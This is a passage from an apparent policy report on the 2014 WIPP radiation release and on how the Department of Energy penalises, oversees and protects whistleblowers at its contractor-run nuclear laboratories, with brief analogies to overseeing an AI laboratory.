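On 5 February, nine days before the drum burst, a truck carrying salt caught fire underground at WIPP, and the smoke and soot damaged important equipment. The fire involved no waste and did not cause the later release, but investigators found some of the same weaknesses behind both accidents, including badly maintained equipment and poorly run safety programmes. Their three reports, one on the fire and two on the release, made 100 recommendations in total.

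The closure disrupted cleanup at federal sites around the country, as Fox News' *Feds highly likely nuclear dump will open in December* reported. Reopening was slow because the contaminated mine had to keep filtering its air, which cut airflow from 425,000 to 60,000 cubic feet a minute. The reduced airflow limited how many people could work underground and whether they could use diesel machinery.

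The department first planned to restart limited disposal in March 2016, although its own risk analysis put the chance of meeting that date at less than 1%. Officials told GAO they had described the schedule to senior decision-makers as "aggressive" without mentioning the odds, because they did not think senior managers would understand the terminology. A department assessment in May 2015 found that pressure to meet the deadline was contributing to poor safety practices during the recovery. The department then moved the date to December 2016, and WIPP resumed placing waste underground in January 2017.

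Estimates of the cost vary widely because they cover different things:

| Estimate | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery, February 2015 | $242m | Restarting limited disposal by March 2016 |
| Recovery, January 2016 | $244m | The same work, finishing in December 2016 |
| Extra running costs | $61.6m | Keeping WIPP staffed and maintained for longer in fiscal 2016 |
| New ventilation, 2015 | $77m to $309m | A permanent system to allow full operations |

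The January 2016 recovery estimate, the extra running costs and the new ventilation add up to between $383 million and $615 million. The drum did not cause all of this cost, since the recovery also dealt with damage from the fire, and the new ventilation would move more air than the old system did before the accidents. But the total excludes the cost to other sites of storing waste they could not ship. A 2016 Los Angeles Times analysis estimated the long-term cost at more than $2 billion, mainly because it included about seven extra years of running the repository.

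### What changed afterwards

Workers sealed the leaking dampers with foam in March 2014, soon after the release. Los Alamos put its remaining nitrate salt drums inside steel boxes, in a structure with temperature control and fire suppression, and treated them in 2017. The Department of Energy also began requiring sites to assess whether the chemicals in their waste could react with each other before sending it to WIPP. It cut both operators' fees, and Los Alamos National Security later lost its contract.

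The drums in Texas were harder to deal with. Savannah River National Laboratory estimated that after eight years they still contained most of their nitrate salts and wheat litter. Its researchers expected the risk of one type of runaway reaction to change as the nitric acid ran out, but they had no long-term experiments to confirm this.

The new rules also did not prevent a similar accident elsewhere. In April 2018 the lids blew off four drums at the department's Idaho site soon after workers had repacked them. The waste and the chemistry were different, but the contractor there had also failed to recognise that it was handling reactive material. The drums had not yet left for WIPP, so the accident did not test whether the certifiers would have stopped them.

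The new ventilation system ran late. GAO's *Nuclear Waste Disposal* (2020) found that WIPP still could not resume full operations and that the office managing the work had many vacancies. By 2022 the system's cost had risen well above a 2018 estimate of $288 million, and its expected start had slipped from 2023 to 2026. *DOE must do better managing risk on WIPP ventilation project, GAO finds* (Leone, 2022) reported that GAO blamed the contractor's inexperience with large projects and the Department of Energy's failure to account fully for the risks.

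WIPP is supposed to operate until the 2080s, but much of its infrastructure is in poor condition, according to GAO's *Nuclear Waste Cleanup*. The operator has to plan the repairs, and GAO found that the department still lacked fully accurate data and a clear way to judge the quality of that planning.

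## What an operator loses when it fails

After the 2014 release, Los Alamos National Security lost about $57 million in fees, a year of its contract and eventually the laboratory itself. Most failures cost an operator far less. The government can respond in six main ways, listed here from roughly the mildest to the harshest:

- It can pay a smaller fee.
- It can refuse to extend the contract, or cancel an extension the operator has already earned.
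- It can impose a civil penalty, meaning a fine that does not require a criminal conviction.
- It can refuse to cover improper costs, or demand repayment.
- It can bring a fraud claim.
- It can replace the operator.

The order is approximate, because a deep fee cut costs the operator much more than a typical fine. But the operator has two large protections, since the government reimburses the operator's ordinary costs and promises to pay the public's claims after a nuclear accident.

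### What the government pays for anyway

When an accident closes a building, the government normally pays for the repairs and for the staff who wait for it to reopen. The exceptions are fairly narrow. For example, in a September 2025 letter about a nuclear safety investigation at Los Alamos, the Department of Energy asked for separate records of the costs of supporting the investigation, because federal law restricts reimbursement of those costs.

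The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 established the indemnity, the promise to pay the public's claims. According to the Department of Energy's *Price-Anderson Act Report to Congress* (2023), it covers anyone who may be legally liable for a nuclear accident arising from the department's contracts, even if they caused it through gross negligence or wilful misconduct. The senators who discussed the law in 1957 meant it to protect even an airline whose badly maintained plane crashed into a reactor. The department can commit the money before Congress appropriates it. The indemnity excludes acts of war, workers' compensation claims, and damage to on-site property used in the activity.

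The indemnity now covers up to about $16.6 billion per accident, according to the Department of Energy (2025). Courts cannot award more than that in total, so the operator would not owe any damages above it. If claims might exceed the cap, the President must send Congress a plan for compensating the victims. In return, operators give up some legal defences. Under the Department of Energy's *Nuclear hazards indemnity agreement* (2024), an operator cannot avoid paying for a sufficiently serious accident by arguing that it was not negligent.

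In February 2025 a federal appeals court took a broad view of when a company without a government contract can claim the indemnity, according to the National Law Review's *Expanded Interpretation of Price-Anderson Act Is Another Positive Sign*. The case involved the Cotter Corporation, which had bought radioactive waste for its own business from another private buyer, years after a government contractor produced it. The department had argued that the connection to its contract was too remote.

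The department argues that it could not carry out its missions without the indemnity and that no adequate alternative exists. It may be right, since few universities could risk a multibillion-dollar judgment. But the indemnity also gives operators less financial reason to prevent a disaster, because they will never have to pay for one.

None of this would automatically protect a company running an AI laboratory, because the Act covers only nuclear accidents. Another statute, Public Law 85-804, lets the government indemnify contractors against other risks but does not require it to.

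### Fines, and the operators that were exempt

In the Price-Anderson Amendments Act of 1988, Congress made the indemnity compulsory for every department contract with a risk of nuclear accident and raised the indemnity limit from $500 million to $9.43 billion. The act also let the department fine indemnified operators and their subcontractors and suppliers for breaking nuclear safety rules.

The U.S. Code caps fines at $100,000 per violation, a limit the Department of Energy adjusts for inflation. Each day of a continuing violation counts separately, so one that lasted 100 days could cost up to $10 million. When setting a fine, the department must consider how serious the violation was, how much the operator was to blame, its record and its ability to pay. An operator can contest a fine before an administrative law judge or in a federal court. Individuals can also face criminal charges if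 they knowingly and wilfully break the rules in a way that causes a nuclear accident, or would have caused one if undetected.

But the 1988 law exempted seven named operators from fines. They included the University of California, which then ran Los Alamos, Livermore and Berkeley, as well as the University of Chicago, Princeton, Battelle and AT&T, a commercial company whose subsidiary ran Sandia for no fee. Nonprofit educational institutions not on the list had their fines cancelled automatically.

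The department could still publish its findings against an operator that was exempt from fines. The Department of Energy (2007) cited the University of California for safety violations at Los Alamos and announced that it would have fined the university $1.1 million without the exemption. That would have been the enforcement programme's largest fine to date, which suggests that fines for operators without an exemption had been small.

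The Energy Policy Act of 2005 replaced these exemptions with a cap. A nonprofit operator now cannot pay more in fines than it receives in fees under the contract in one year. Contracts signed before 8 August 2005 kept the old exemptions, according to the Department of Energy's *Procedural Rules for DOE Nuclear Activities*. To count as a nonprofit, an operator must not pass any of its earnings to individuals or for-profit companies. Triad may qualify, given its owners, but the cap would help it little, because its yearly fee is more than 40 times the record fine that the University of California escaped.

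NNSA often cuts a contractor's fee instead of fining it. It proposed no fine for Triad's five violations at the plutonium building in 2021 because, according to a Department of Energy notice, it had already "substantially reduced" the company's fee. A news report reposted by the Los Alamos Study Group, a local watchdog, put the reduction at $1.4 million, only partly for those events. Triad still earned at least 87% of its award fee that year. NNSA's *Fact Sheet, Preliminary Notice of Violation for Triad National Security, LLC* (2023) gives the same reason for not fining Triad over five more violations, including failures in radiation protection.

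When an operator breaks worker safety rules, the U.S. Code requires the Department of Energy to choose between a fine and a contract penalty, so that the operator isn't punished twice for the same mistake. But if the department chooses a small fee cut instead of a fine, the operator may face very little punishment.

Enforcement can also be slow. In December 2018, a month after Triad took over, a lifting attachment and its load fell from a vehicle and seriously injured a subcontractor's worker. The citation came almost two years later, in November 2020 (NNSA's *Preliminary Notices of Violation*). For lesser problems, the department may send only a letter. It did so in July 2026 over how Los Alamos decides which radioactive sources to count when it classifies a building's hazards (Department of Energy's *Enforcement Letter, Triad National Security, LLC* (2026)).

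### Los Alamos under three operators

| Operator | Years | Owners |
|---|---|---|
| University of California | 1943 to 2006 | A public university acting alone |
| Los Alamos National Security | 2006 to 2018 | University of California, Bechtel, Babcock & Wilcox, URS |
| Triad | 2018 to now | University of California, Battelle, Texas A&M |

The for-profit consortium was supposed to restore order after more than a decade of security lapses, management errors and accounting scandals, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Los Alamos lab contractor loses $57 million over nuclear waste accident* (2015). In fiscal 2014 it could earn up to $63.4 million in fees, more than Triad could earn in fiscal 2025 for running a much bigger operation.

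NNSA paid Los Alamos National Security, LLC $6.25 million. NNSA had praised much of the company's work that year, but the decision did not reflect the whole year's work. NNSA's *Los Alamos National Security, LLC Fiscal Year 2014 Performance Evaluation Report* (2014) rated the company "Very Good" on nuclear weapons and "Unsatisfactory" on operations, mainly because of the waste drum. NNSA then declared a "first degree" performance failure, a category for damage and cleanup costs above $2.5 million, as Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *More WIPP Fallout* explains.

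NNSA also refused the company its next one-year extension and took back one it had already earned. The contract would now end on 1 October 2017, according to Physics Today's *NNSA cuts funding for LANL contractor* (2015).

Watchdog groups had asked for a smaller cut. In *LANS' performance award fees for FY 2014* (2014), the Project on Government Oversight urged the Secretary of Energy to reduce the incentive fee by at least half, and complained that the company had previously received large fees and extensions through waivers of the performance standards. According to Nuclear Watch New Mexico (2014), Congress later required NNSA to report such waivers to its committees, which effectively ended the practice.

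James Conca, a nuclear waste scientist, told the Los Angeles Times that the federal government was punishing many people for one person's terrible mistake, and that taking away 90% of the operator's profit would fix nothing. His first complaint is weak, because the department's investigators found failures of management and review as well as the wrong word in the procedure. His second is more reasonable, since a fee cut doesn't repair anything by itself.

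Replacing the company took much longer than cutting its fee. Triad took over in November 2018, 13 months after the contract's revised end date and nearly five years after the drum burst. Most of the staff stayed, as they had in 2006.

The University of California also stayed, as part-owner of both the consortium and Triad. Bechtel lost its share of Los Alamos but still has one in Livermore. A company with similar owners earned a "Very Good" rating and a contract extension there in the same year as the Los Alamos fee cut, according to a trade press report reposted by the Los Alamos Study Group. Losing a laboratory hurts a company but does not necessarily stop it from running others.

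### Who paid New Mexico

In December 2014 New Mexico proposed $54.3 million in fines against the Department of Energy and the operators of Los Alamos and the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant for breaking waste rules. The department and Los Alamos National Security at first replied that the state had no jurisdiction to fine the laboratory. In January 2016 the parties settled for projects worth $74 million, according to the department. About $46 million was for roads, $20 million for water projects, and $8 million for emergency services and safety reviews.

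In the *General Principles of Agreement* (2015), the Department of Energy promised to pay the full cost of the projects, moving money within its budget if necessary, and the state dropped all its claims against the operators. The state also agreed not to punish violations that the new reviews uncovered, as long as the department and its operators corrected them.

The Albuquerque Journal's *Settlement over WIPP and LANL violations finalized* (2016) reports that Ryan Flynn, the state's environment secretary, said a large portion of the settlement money came from the bonus NNSA had withheld from Los Alamos National Security. The rest came from parts of the department's budget outside operations and cleanup at the two sites. So the operators contributed only through fees they had already lost, and the government could otherwise have used that money for something else.

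New Mexico got more than it first demanded, but some of the money went to roads and water pipes at Los Alamos, which the federal government owns. Critics argued that the government should have funded those projects anyway, according to Fox News' *US, New Mexico ink $74 million in settlements over nuclear radiation leak*.

### Fraud claims at Sandia and Hanford

The False Claims Act lets the government sue a contractor that knowingly charges it for something it does not owe, and recover up to three times its loss. In August 2015 Sandia Corporation, the Lockheed Martin subsidiary that then ran Sandia, paid $4,790,042 to settle such a claim. The Department of Justice's *Sandia Corporation Agrees to Pay $4.7 Million to Resolve Allegations* (2015) alleges that between 2008 and 2012 the company used federal money to lobby the government to extend its contract without considering other bidders.

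The department's Inspector General had reported nine months earlier that the company lobbied senior Obama administration officials and key lawmakers, according to the Center for Public Integrity. Sandia Corporation did not admit liability. A spokeswoman said the company had thought the spending was allowable but had "acted too early and too independently", according to Chemistry World's *Lockheed Martin subsidiary allegedly misappropriated public funds to lobby Congress*. The company paid the settlement out of its $26 million fee.

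The largest fraud settlements at Hanford, the old plutonium site in Washington State, involved much more money. In November 2016 Bechtel and URS, both part-owners of the Los Alamos operator, agreed to pay $125 million over allegations that they had charged for substandard materials and testing at a waste treatment plant and used federal money for lobbying. In September 2020 Bechtel and AECOM, which had bought URS, agreed to pay another $57.75 million over allegedly inflated labour charges. Neither settlement established liability, and both concerned a contract to build a plant, which gives a company more opportunities to overcharge than running an existing laboratory does.

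### Contract management on GAO's high-risk list

GAO keeps a list of federal activities that are especially vulnerable to fraud, waste, abuse and mismanagement. The Department of Energy's contract management has been on it since 1990 because of the department's poor oversight of its contractors. The listing is a criticism of the department, and operators lose nothing because of it.

GAO has narrowed the listing twice. In 2009 it removed the Office of Science, which had improved, but kept NNSA and the office responsible for cleaning up old nuclear sites. In 2013 it limited the listing to those two offices' contracts and major projects. The department was still on the list in the 2025 update, although ExchangeMonitor's *GAO 2025 high-risk update cites progress for DOE nuclear cleanup* (2025) reported some progress on cleanup. In February 2025 GAO warned that NNSA was not monitoring whether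 its own reforms might increase the risk of fraud and waste. The department's oversight of contractors was still listed in August 2026 (GAO, 2026).

### Whether larger fees improve conduct

The money an operator loses is usually small beside the sums it manages or the damage it causes:

| Case | Operator's loss | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos safety violations before 2006 | Nothing, instead of $1.1m | Would have been a record fine |
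| Plutonium building, 2021 | $1.4m | Recent yearly fees of about $50m |
| Sandia lobbying | $4.8m | A contract worth $2.4bn a year |
| 2014 release | $57m | $383m to $615m for recovery and new ventilation |

The $4.8 million settlement over improper lobbying was about 0.2% of the value of the Sandia contract, as reported in *Nuclear Contractor To Pay $4.8M Over Improper Lobbying*, but 18% of the company's $26 million fee. An operator's owners are likely to care more about the share of the fee, because the fee is the only part of the contract money they keep.

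The best argument for larger fees is that an operator with $60 million at stake has more reason to fix a problem than one with $5 million. A commercial parent company can also replace managers who lose it money. Before 2006, the University of California had little to lose from fines, and Los Alamos, which it ran, had repeated safety and security failures.

But the consortium that replaced it had far more to lose, and both the long pause in the plutonium building and the drum accident happened under its management. The 90% fee cut didn't bring a quick recovery, since Los Alamos was still failing the department's review of criticality safety more than two years later. The criticality safety programme improved under Triad, which has no commercial owners, but some of the improvement probably came from work begun before Triad arrived, and the violations in 2021 make it harder to credit the change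 of ownership.

Livermore's good rating in 2014, under similar owners, suggests that commercial ownership isn't to blame for everything. GAO's list is weak evidence that it matters. Universities and nonprofits have a larger role at the Office of Science's laboratories, which came off the list in 2009, than at NNSA's, where the operators generally include for-profit companies. But NNSA also has more dangerous work and bigger construction projects, so the difference may have little to do with profit.

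Larger fees may also have side effects. According to GAO, a congressional advisory panel concluded in 2014 that NNSA's fee structure encouraged detailed supervision of small tasks and had helped weaken trust between NNSA and its operators. If each task carries a fee, both sides have a reason to argue about whether the operator completed it.

The threat of replacement probably matters more than the fee, because an operator that loses its contract also loses every future fee. But the department seldom makes the threat credible. It has extended the contracts for seven of the ten Office of Science laboratories without competition, according to the DOE Office of Science's *Management and Operating (M&O) Contracts*. Battelle has run Pacific Northwest National Laboratory since 1965 without having to compete to keep it. Still, the department held full competitions for Fermilab in 2024 and for the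 Jefferson laboratory in Virginia in 2026, so an operator cannot be certain of keeping its contract.

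## How closely the government should supervise an operator

An operator can be fined or lose part of its fee only if someone notices that it has failed. Many people watch a Department of Energy laboratory, but most of them cannot order it to do anything. Since the 1990s, several commissions have complained that the department supervises its operators too closely, while auditors and safety inspectors have complained that it knows too little about their work. Both complaints are largely justified, because the department has asked operators for a lot of paperwork but has too few people who can judge the work it describes.

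### Who watches a laboratory

The Department of Energy regulates nuclear safety at its own sites. *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Sosson, 2026) quotes the law that describes the Secretary of Energy as "operator and regulator" of defence nuclear facilities. States can enforce waste laws, as New Mexico did after the 2014 release, but no outside agency licenses the plutonium building at Los Alamos the way the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses a commercial reactor.

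| Body | What it can demand or order | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Field office | Changes to the work, corrections, a halt to operations | Change department-wide rules |
| Headquarters | New rules, and anything a field office can order | Spend money that Congress has not provided |
| Office of Enterprise Assessments | Access to sites, staff and documents | Direct the work or set policy |
| Inspector General | Documents, by subpoena if necessary | Make managers follow its advice |
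| Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) | Access, and reports from the Secretary | Direct the work, license or fine |
| GAO | Access to records | Make the department follow its advice |
| Congress | Almost anything, by passing a law | Run a laboratory day to day |

The field office does most of the daily supervision, because its staff know the site and its hazards best. Headquarters is supposed to check the field offices and look for problems that several sites share.

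The Office of Enterprise Assessments has only indirect power over an operator. The Department of Energy's *Independent Oversight Program* (2026), an order the department approved in August, requires inspectors who find an imminent danger to tell the responsible federal manager as soon as possible, and in writing within 24 hours. The manager must then reduce the risk. The operator must correct the inspectors' formal findings, but if managers dispute the facts, the disagreement can go as high as the Deputy Secretary.

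The Inspector General audits the department and investigates fraud and other crimes, which prosecutors can then take to court. Operators have to help the Inspector General. Fermilab's contract requirements, for example, include one order on reporting fraud, waste and abuse to the office and another on cooperating with it.

The Safety Board can send the Secretary a formal recommendation. The Secretary must respond but can reject it, as the department did with a 2019 recommendation about the tritium plant at Savannah River. The Board then required the department to report every year on safety improvements there. The department missed the April 2026 deadline.

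Congress has the most power over NNSA but the least time to use it. It authorises NNSA's work in the yearly defence bill and funds it in a separate spending bill. At hearings on those bills, members have questioned NNSA about the cost of plutonium cores, delays to its projects and cuts to its nonproliferation staff, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

### How an operator checks itself

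The government gets much of its information about an operator from the operator itself. Under contractor assurance, the operator inspects its own work, records the problems it finds, ranks them by seriousness, fixes them and reports the results. Federal staff check whether this system works and inspect more closely where it seems weak. The Department of Energy's *Policy for Federal Oversight and Contractor Assurance Systems* (2016) extended contractor assurance from safety and security to business and finance.

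Relying on an operator's system for checking its own work is reasonable, since the operator has far more staff than its field office and knows the work better. Federal staff must also make some checks of their own at nuclear facilities, however good the operator's system is. But an operator has an interest in reporting good results, and NNSA's trust in such reports contributed to the 2012 break-in at Y-12.

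### The case that supervision is too detailed

In 1995 a task force under Robert Galvin, the former head of Motorola, told the department that detailed rules and constant direction from Washington were wasting the laboratories' time. It proposed moving the laboratories into an independent corporation, but Congress never did so. In 2012 a National Academies committee found that trust between NNSA and the weapons laboratories had broken down.

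The panel that criticised NNSA's fees in 2014 also concluded that the 1999 reform that created the agency had failed. Norman Augustine, a former chief of Lockheed Martin, and Richard Mies, a retired admiral, led the panel. A year later, a commission on the Department of Energy's laboratories urged the department to hold operators accountable for results and let them choose their methods.

These groups relied heavily on interviews and site visits, and many of the people they met worked for operators and stood to gain from lighter supervision. The later groups had also read the earlier reports, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Still, the groups included people with long experience running large technical organisations, and nobody has shown that the rules the groups complained about made the laboratories safer.

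The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* cites experts who thought that the best government sponsors set only "the what" and let laboratories decide "the how". That is good advice for research but not for safety, because a decision about "the how", such as the choice of cat litter for a waste drum, can cause an accident.

### The case that supervision is too thin

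The broadest evidence on the other side is a 2024 review by the department's own Office of Enterprise Assessments. The office examined about 4,000 problems that contractors had recorded at nine sites, and judged that the contractors had handled a quarter of them inadequately. Four contractors had labelled hundreds of violations and deficiencies as optional improvements, lessons learned or suggestions, and so fixed them late or not at all.

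GAO's *DOE Contracting* (2026), which describes those findings, also looked at three companies that clean up old nuclear sites. These companies do not run laboratories, and GAO did not choose them to be representative, but they use the same kind of assurance system. The field offices at Hanford and Idaho declared their contractors' systems effective without defining "effective". At Hanford, the contractor found in its own review that it had improperly closed and poorly documented 13 of 33 serious problems.

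In Idaho, workers had 15 radiation-safety incidents in eight months, some because they were not wearing their radiation badges. A local official told GAO that the case could count for or against the system, which identified the trend, but only after the fifteenth incident. Officials at the cleanup office's headquarters did not know about the incidents, although the field office said it had included them in a quarterly report. Headquarters had not done its planned assessments of the field offices since 2020.

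Contractor and department staff also rate the contractors' assurance systems differently. In a March 2026 survey by a contractors' group, which only 61 people answered, 62% of contractor staff called the systems effective, while 67% of department staff called them only "somewhat effective".

### Paperwork and expert scrutiny

Both sides can be right, because an operator can spend a great deal of time on reports that no qualified person uses. For example, a 2023 review found that staff at the Los Alamos cleanup contractor, a separate company from Triad, thought the assurance system got in the way of their work. They were also reluctant to record problems, and managers pressed them to rank problems as minor, so the system gave the government poor information.

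Headquarters tracks few of the problems that contractors record. The Hanford contractor recorded 2,734 problems in fiscal 2024, and the field office tracked 346 of the company's problems that year. The cleanup office's headquarters tracked only 24 at Hanford from 2024 and 2025 combined. Tracking every problem from headquarters would be impractical, but officials there could not explain to GAO how they had chosen which ones to track.

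The accidents at Los Alamos also suggest that expertise matters more than the number of documents. Federal staff found violations in the plutonium building that its workers had missed, and a chemist might have caught the cat litter mistake that the paperwork hid.

An agency supervising an AI laboratory would face the same choice. It could require a long safety checklist for every model or employ people able to rerun the most important tests. The checklist would be cheaper but would probably catch fewer problems.

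The distinction does not settle every argument. Expert visits also take up an operator's time, and a scientist may resent an inspector's questions as much as filling in a form. Some rules matter in themselves, such as the limit on how much plutonium can go in a glovebox. Cutting paperwork improves supervision only if the department has experts who can supervise the operator.

### Fewer rules

The department has begun cutting its rules. In August 2026 it announced that it had revised or cancelled about 58 directives under an initiative formerly called Project Velocity, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Rebranded DOE initiative meant to review operation at national labs* (2026). The department wants to give scientists and technicians more time for their work while keeping them safe. Wilden's *At Nuclear Deterrence Summit, Lab Directors Frame Regulatory Reform* (2026) reports that laboratory directors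 had backed regulatory reform at a conference earlier in the year.

Critics think the department is cutting protection along with the paperwork. Tri-Valley CAREs, a group that monitors Livermore, warns in *DOE Moving Forward with Project Velocity* that weaker oversight is likely to increase risks just as NNSA expands production. One proposed change does affect a substantive rule, the principle that radiation doses should be as low as reasonably achievable. The Safety Board has asked for a memorandum from the Secretary whose title refers to removing that principle from all the department's rules, but the department has not provided it.

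The August order on independent inspections is also worrying. It bars the Office of Enterprise Assessments from duplicating "any effort which is subject to Contractor Assurance Systems". These systems are supposed to cover every part of an operator's work, so a strict reading would leave the office with very little to inspect. The order does, however, require inspectors to evaluate the assurance systems and let them pursue serious doubts about earlier checks. How much they can still inspect will probably depend on how managers interpret the order.

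### Fewer people

The department also has fewer people to supervise contractors. In 2024 GAO reported that NNSA had about 1,800 federal employees overseeing more than 55,000 contractor employees. The Spokesman-Review reported that federal staff at Hanford, a site with about 13,000 workers, fell from 305 to 209 in fiscal 2025. The cleanup office as a whole ended that year with 856 federal employees, according to E&E News' *Congressional watchdog raises alarm over staff shortage at DOE*.

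| Organisation | Federal staff | Contractor staff | Contractor staff per federal employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNSA, 2024 | About 1,800 | More than 55,000 | About 31 |
| Cleanup office, end of fiscal 2025 | 856 | More than 25,000 | About 29 |
| Hanford, end of fiscal 2025 | 209 | Nearly 13,000 | About 60 |

These ratios are crude because many contractor employees do ordinary jobs that need little federal attention, and many federal employees don't do inspections. The loss of specialists is a better indicator. According to GAO, the cleanup office lost 14 nuclear engineers in 2025 and had 19 left and 23 vacancies. Most of the 409 people who left the office that year took the Trump administration's offer of paid leave followed by resignation.

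In 2023 the cleanup office estimated that it needed 1,515 people. It now proposes a target of 950 (American Nuclear Society, 2026) and has permission to make 174 hires. The lower target alone reduces its shortage at the end of fiscal 2025 from about 660 people to 94.

NNSA is trying to rebuild its federal workforce. Its head told lawmakers in April 2026 that it planned to hire about 100 federal employees (Salem 2026, *NNSA Williams*). The Department of Energy's *Federal Salaries and Expenses* requests money for 1,992 full-time-equivalent staff in fiscal 2027. But NNSA's sites now employ about 60,000 people, so even if it filled every post, the ratio of federal staff to site workers would be almost the same as in 2024.

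### A Safety Board with one member

The Safety Board should have five members and needs three for a quorum. It had been short of members for years when its chair, Joyce Connery, retired in January 2025 and left it with two (DNFSB Office of the Inspector General, 2025). After another member's term ended that October, only Patricia Lee remained (Nuclear News, *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum*, 2025). Her term ends in October 2027, and if nobody joins before then, the Board could have no members.

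GAO warned that after a year without a quorum, the Board could do little more than give nonbinding advice, according to The Spokesman-Review. That year ended in January 2026. The Secretary could always reject the Board's recommendations, but he had to respond to them formally, whereas he can ignore informal advice. The White House does not seem to want to close the Board, since it requested $45 million and 120 full-time staff for it in fiscal 2027 (ExchangeMonitor, *Morning Briefing*, 2026).

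The Board's staff can still inspect, but the department has restricted what they see. In a March 2026 memorandum, it told field offices to withhold draft rules and internal deliberations, and to refer to headquarters any request that might exceed the Board's authority. The department argued that the Board only advises, that the Board's staff had sometimes asked for too much, and that the law excludes the safety of nuclear weapons themselves from the Board's functions.

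DNFSB (2026) replied in April that the law entitles it to whatever access it "considers necessary", including information about weapons when its work requires it. The department had made similar arguments in 2018, and Congress responded by strengthening the Board's right of access. The Board has the better reading of the statute. The department is right that the Board cannot direct operations, but the Board can request documents without doing so.

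In July DNFSB (2026) told Congress that the department had explicitly denied eight requests in six months, whereas the previous report had listed no formal denials. The Board called the problems the most significant in its history. NNSA had excluded the Board's staff from a regular safety call, explaining that the call was only for NNSA and its contractors. The Board could not complete a review of the electrical testers used on nuclear explosives at Pantex, and it had not received the department's annual report on criticality safety, due in January. In late November, *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reported on the Board's limited access to the nuclear site in Nevada.

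## What protects employees who report problems

Because so few federal staff oversee the laboratories, the government often depends on an operator's employees to report problems. These reports may embarrass the company, and it may punish the employees who make them. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, the main law against such retaliation in the civil service, doesn't protect staff at Los Alamos because they work for Triad, not the government.

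Three sets of rules protect contractor employees who report problems: a nuclear safety law, a Department of Energy programme and a law for federal contractors in general. The programme offers protections similar to those of civil servants, according to the department's *Revisions to the DOE Contractor Employee Protection Program* (2019). Complaints can take years, and none of the three sets of rules is much use to someone who has lost a security clearance.

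### Three sets of rules

The nuclear safety law, 42 U.S.C. § 5851, protects employees who report violations of the Atomic Energy Act or the Energy Reorganization Act, refuse to take part in a violation, or testify about one. It covers department contractors that have the nuclear indemnity, except those in the naval reactor programme.

The department's own programme, known as Part 708 in the federal regulations, covers many more kinds of problem. Under the eCFR's *DOE Contractor Employee Protection Program* (2019), employees can also complain of retaliation for refusing dangerous work, but only if they first asked the employer to remove the danger.

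Section 4712 of Title 41 of the U.S. Code protects federal contractor employees who report problems. Congress created it in 2013 as a four-year pilot and made it permanent in December 2016.

| | Nuclear safety law | Part 708 | Federal contractor law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected reports | Violations of two nuclear statutes | Substantial violations of any law, serious dangers, fraud, gross mismanagement or waste, abuse of authority | Violations of law related to a federal contract, serious public dangers, gross mismanagement or waste, abuse of authority |
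| Deadline to complain | 180 days | 90 days | 3 years |
| Who investigates | Labor Department | Energy Department's Office of Hearings and Appeals | The agency's inspector general |
| Who decides | Labor Department | A judge in the same office | The head of the agency |
| Remedies | Job back, back pay, damages, legal costs | Job back, back pay, legal costs, other relief | Job back, back pay, damages, legal costs |
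| Access to federal court | After a year without a final decision | No clear right | After a denial, or 210 days without an order |

The burden of proof is much the same under all three and favours the employee. The employee only has to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The employer must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same without the report.

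The rules differ on whom an employee can safely tell, though neither lists journalists. Part 708 protects reports to a department official, a member of Congress, a contractor higher up the chain or anyone who counts as the employer. The federal contractor law protects a report inside the company only if it goes to someone responsible for investigating or dealing with misconduct.

An employee generally cannot use Part 708 and another legal route at once for the same facts, and has only 90 days to choose Part 708. The choice matters because Part 708 has the weakest enforcement of the three routes. If an operator ignores an order to rehire someone, the department may refuse to reimburse some of its costs or end its contract, but does not have to do either, according to the eCFR's *Investigation, Hearing, and Decision Process*. In 1998 a federal judge threw out an employee's attempt to make the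 department enforce a $300,000 award, and called the programme "a mere milquetoast of a regulation". The department rewrote the regulation the next year but did not fix the weakness in enforcement.

Under the federal contractor law, the agency must go to court if a contractor disobeys its order, and the employee can also sue. The law bars a contractor from punishing an employee for reporting a problem even if a federal official asks it to, unless the request is an order that the official has authority to give and that leaves the contractor no choice. The Energy Department's standard contract lets a contracting officer demand an employee's removal, so an operator might be able to argue that it had to obey.

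### A safety manager in Idaho

A recent case shows how Part 708 works when the employee wins. Kiewit Nuclear Solutions, a subcontractor building a spent fuel facility at the department's Idaho site, hired Addam Pack as a safety manager in 2024. He could not find records showing that workers' respirators fitted or that doctors had cleared the workers to wear them. He also measured noise levels that he thought required a programme to protect workers' hearing. He reported both problems to managers from November 2024. Kiewit dismissed him on 4 April 2025, citing lack of work.

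In the Department of Energy's *In the Matter of Addam Pack* (2026), the judge did not believe Kiewit's explanation. The project Pack had worked on was still going ten months later, and a manager testified that the company had split his work into two jobs. One of Kiewit's experts had warned in an email that the yearly cost of the hearing programme would be "very significant" across the company. Pack had to show only that he reasonably believed Kiewit had broken the rules, not that it actually had.

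Pack complained in May 2025 and won in May 2026, but the judge had not yet decided whether he would get his job back or how much money he was due, and Kiewit could still appeal. He had also asked for an outside official to reform the company's safety culture and for the managers involved to be removed. The judge said most of this was beyond her power, because Part 708 exists to compensate the employee, not to reform the employer.

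Pack probably could not have used the nuclear safety law, because he reported noise and dust, not violations of the nuclear statutes, and because he worked on a project for the naval reactor programme.

### What GAO found in 2016

The fullest study of these protections is GAO's *Department of Energy* (2016). The auditors read 87 Part 708 case files from ten sites, covering fiscal years 2009 to 2014. They also visited Los Alamos, Hanford and Savannah River, and reviewed the department's surveys of whether staff felt free to speak up.

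Outside experts ran the best surveys for the department at five sites, where 62% to 92% of staff responded. Of the contractor employees who answered, 60% to 78% agreed that management did not tolerate retaliation. Some of the others may have had no opinion, but a large minority were still unwilling to say that it was safe to raise a concern.

The contractors' own surveys were much less reliable. In one, only about 5% of employees responded. At Savannah River, responses all but stopped within hours after an employee asked whether the electronic folder for completed surveys would keep them anonymous. At Hanford, officials had to abandon a survey because people could link answers to names. When they ran it again, employees said some managers had pressed them to answer favourably.

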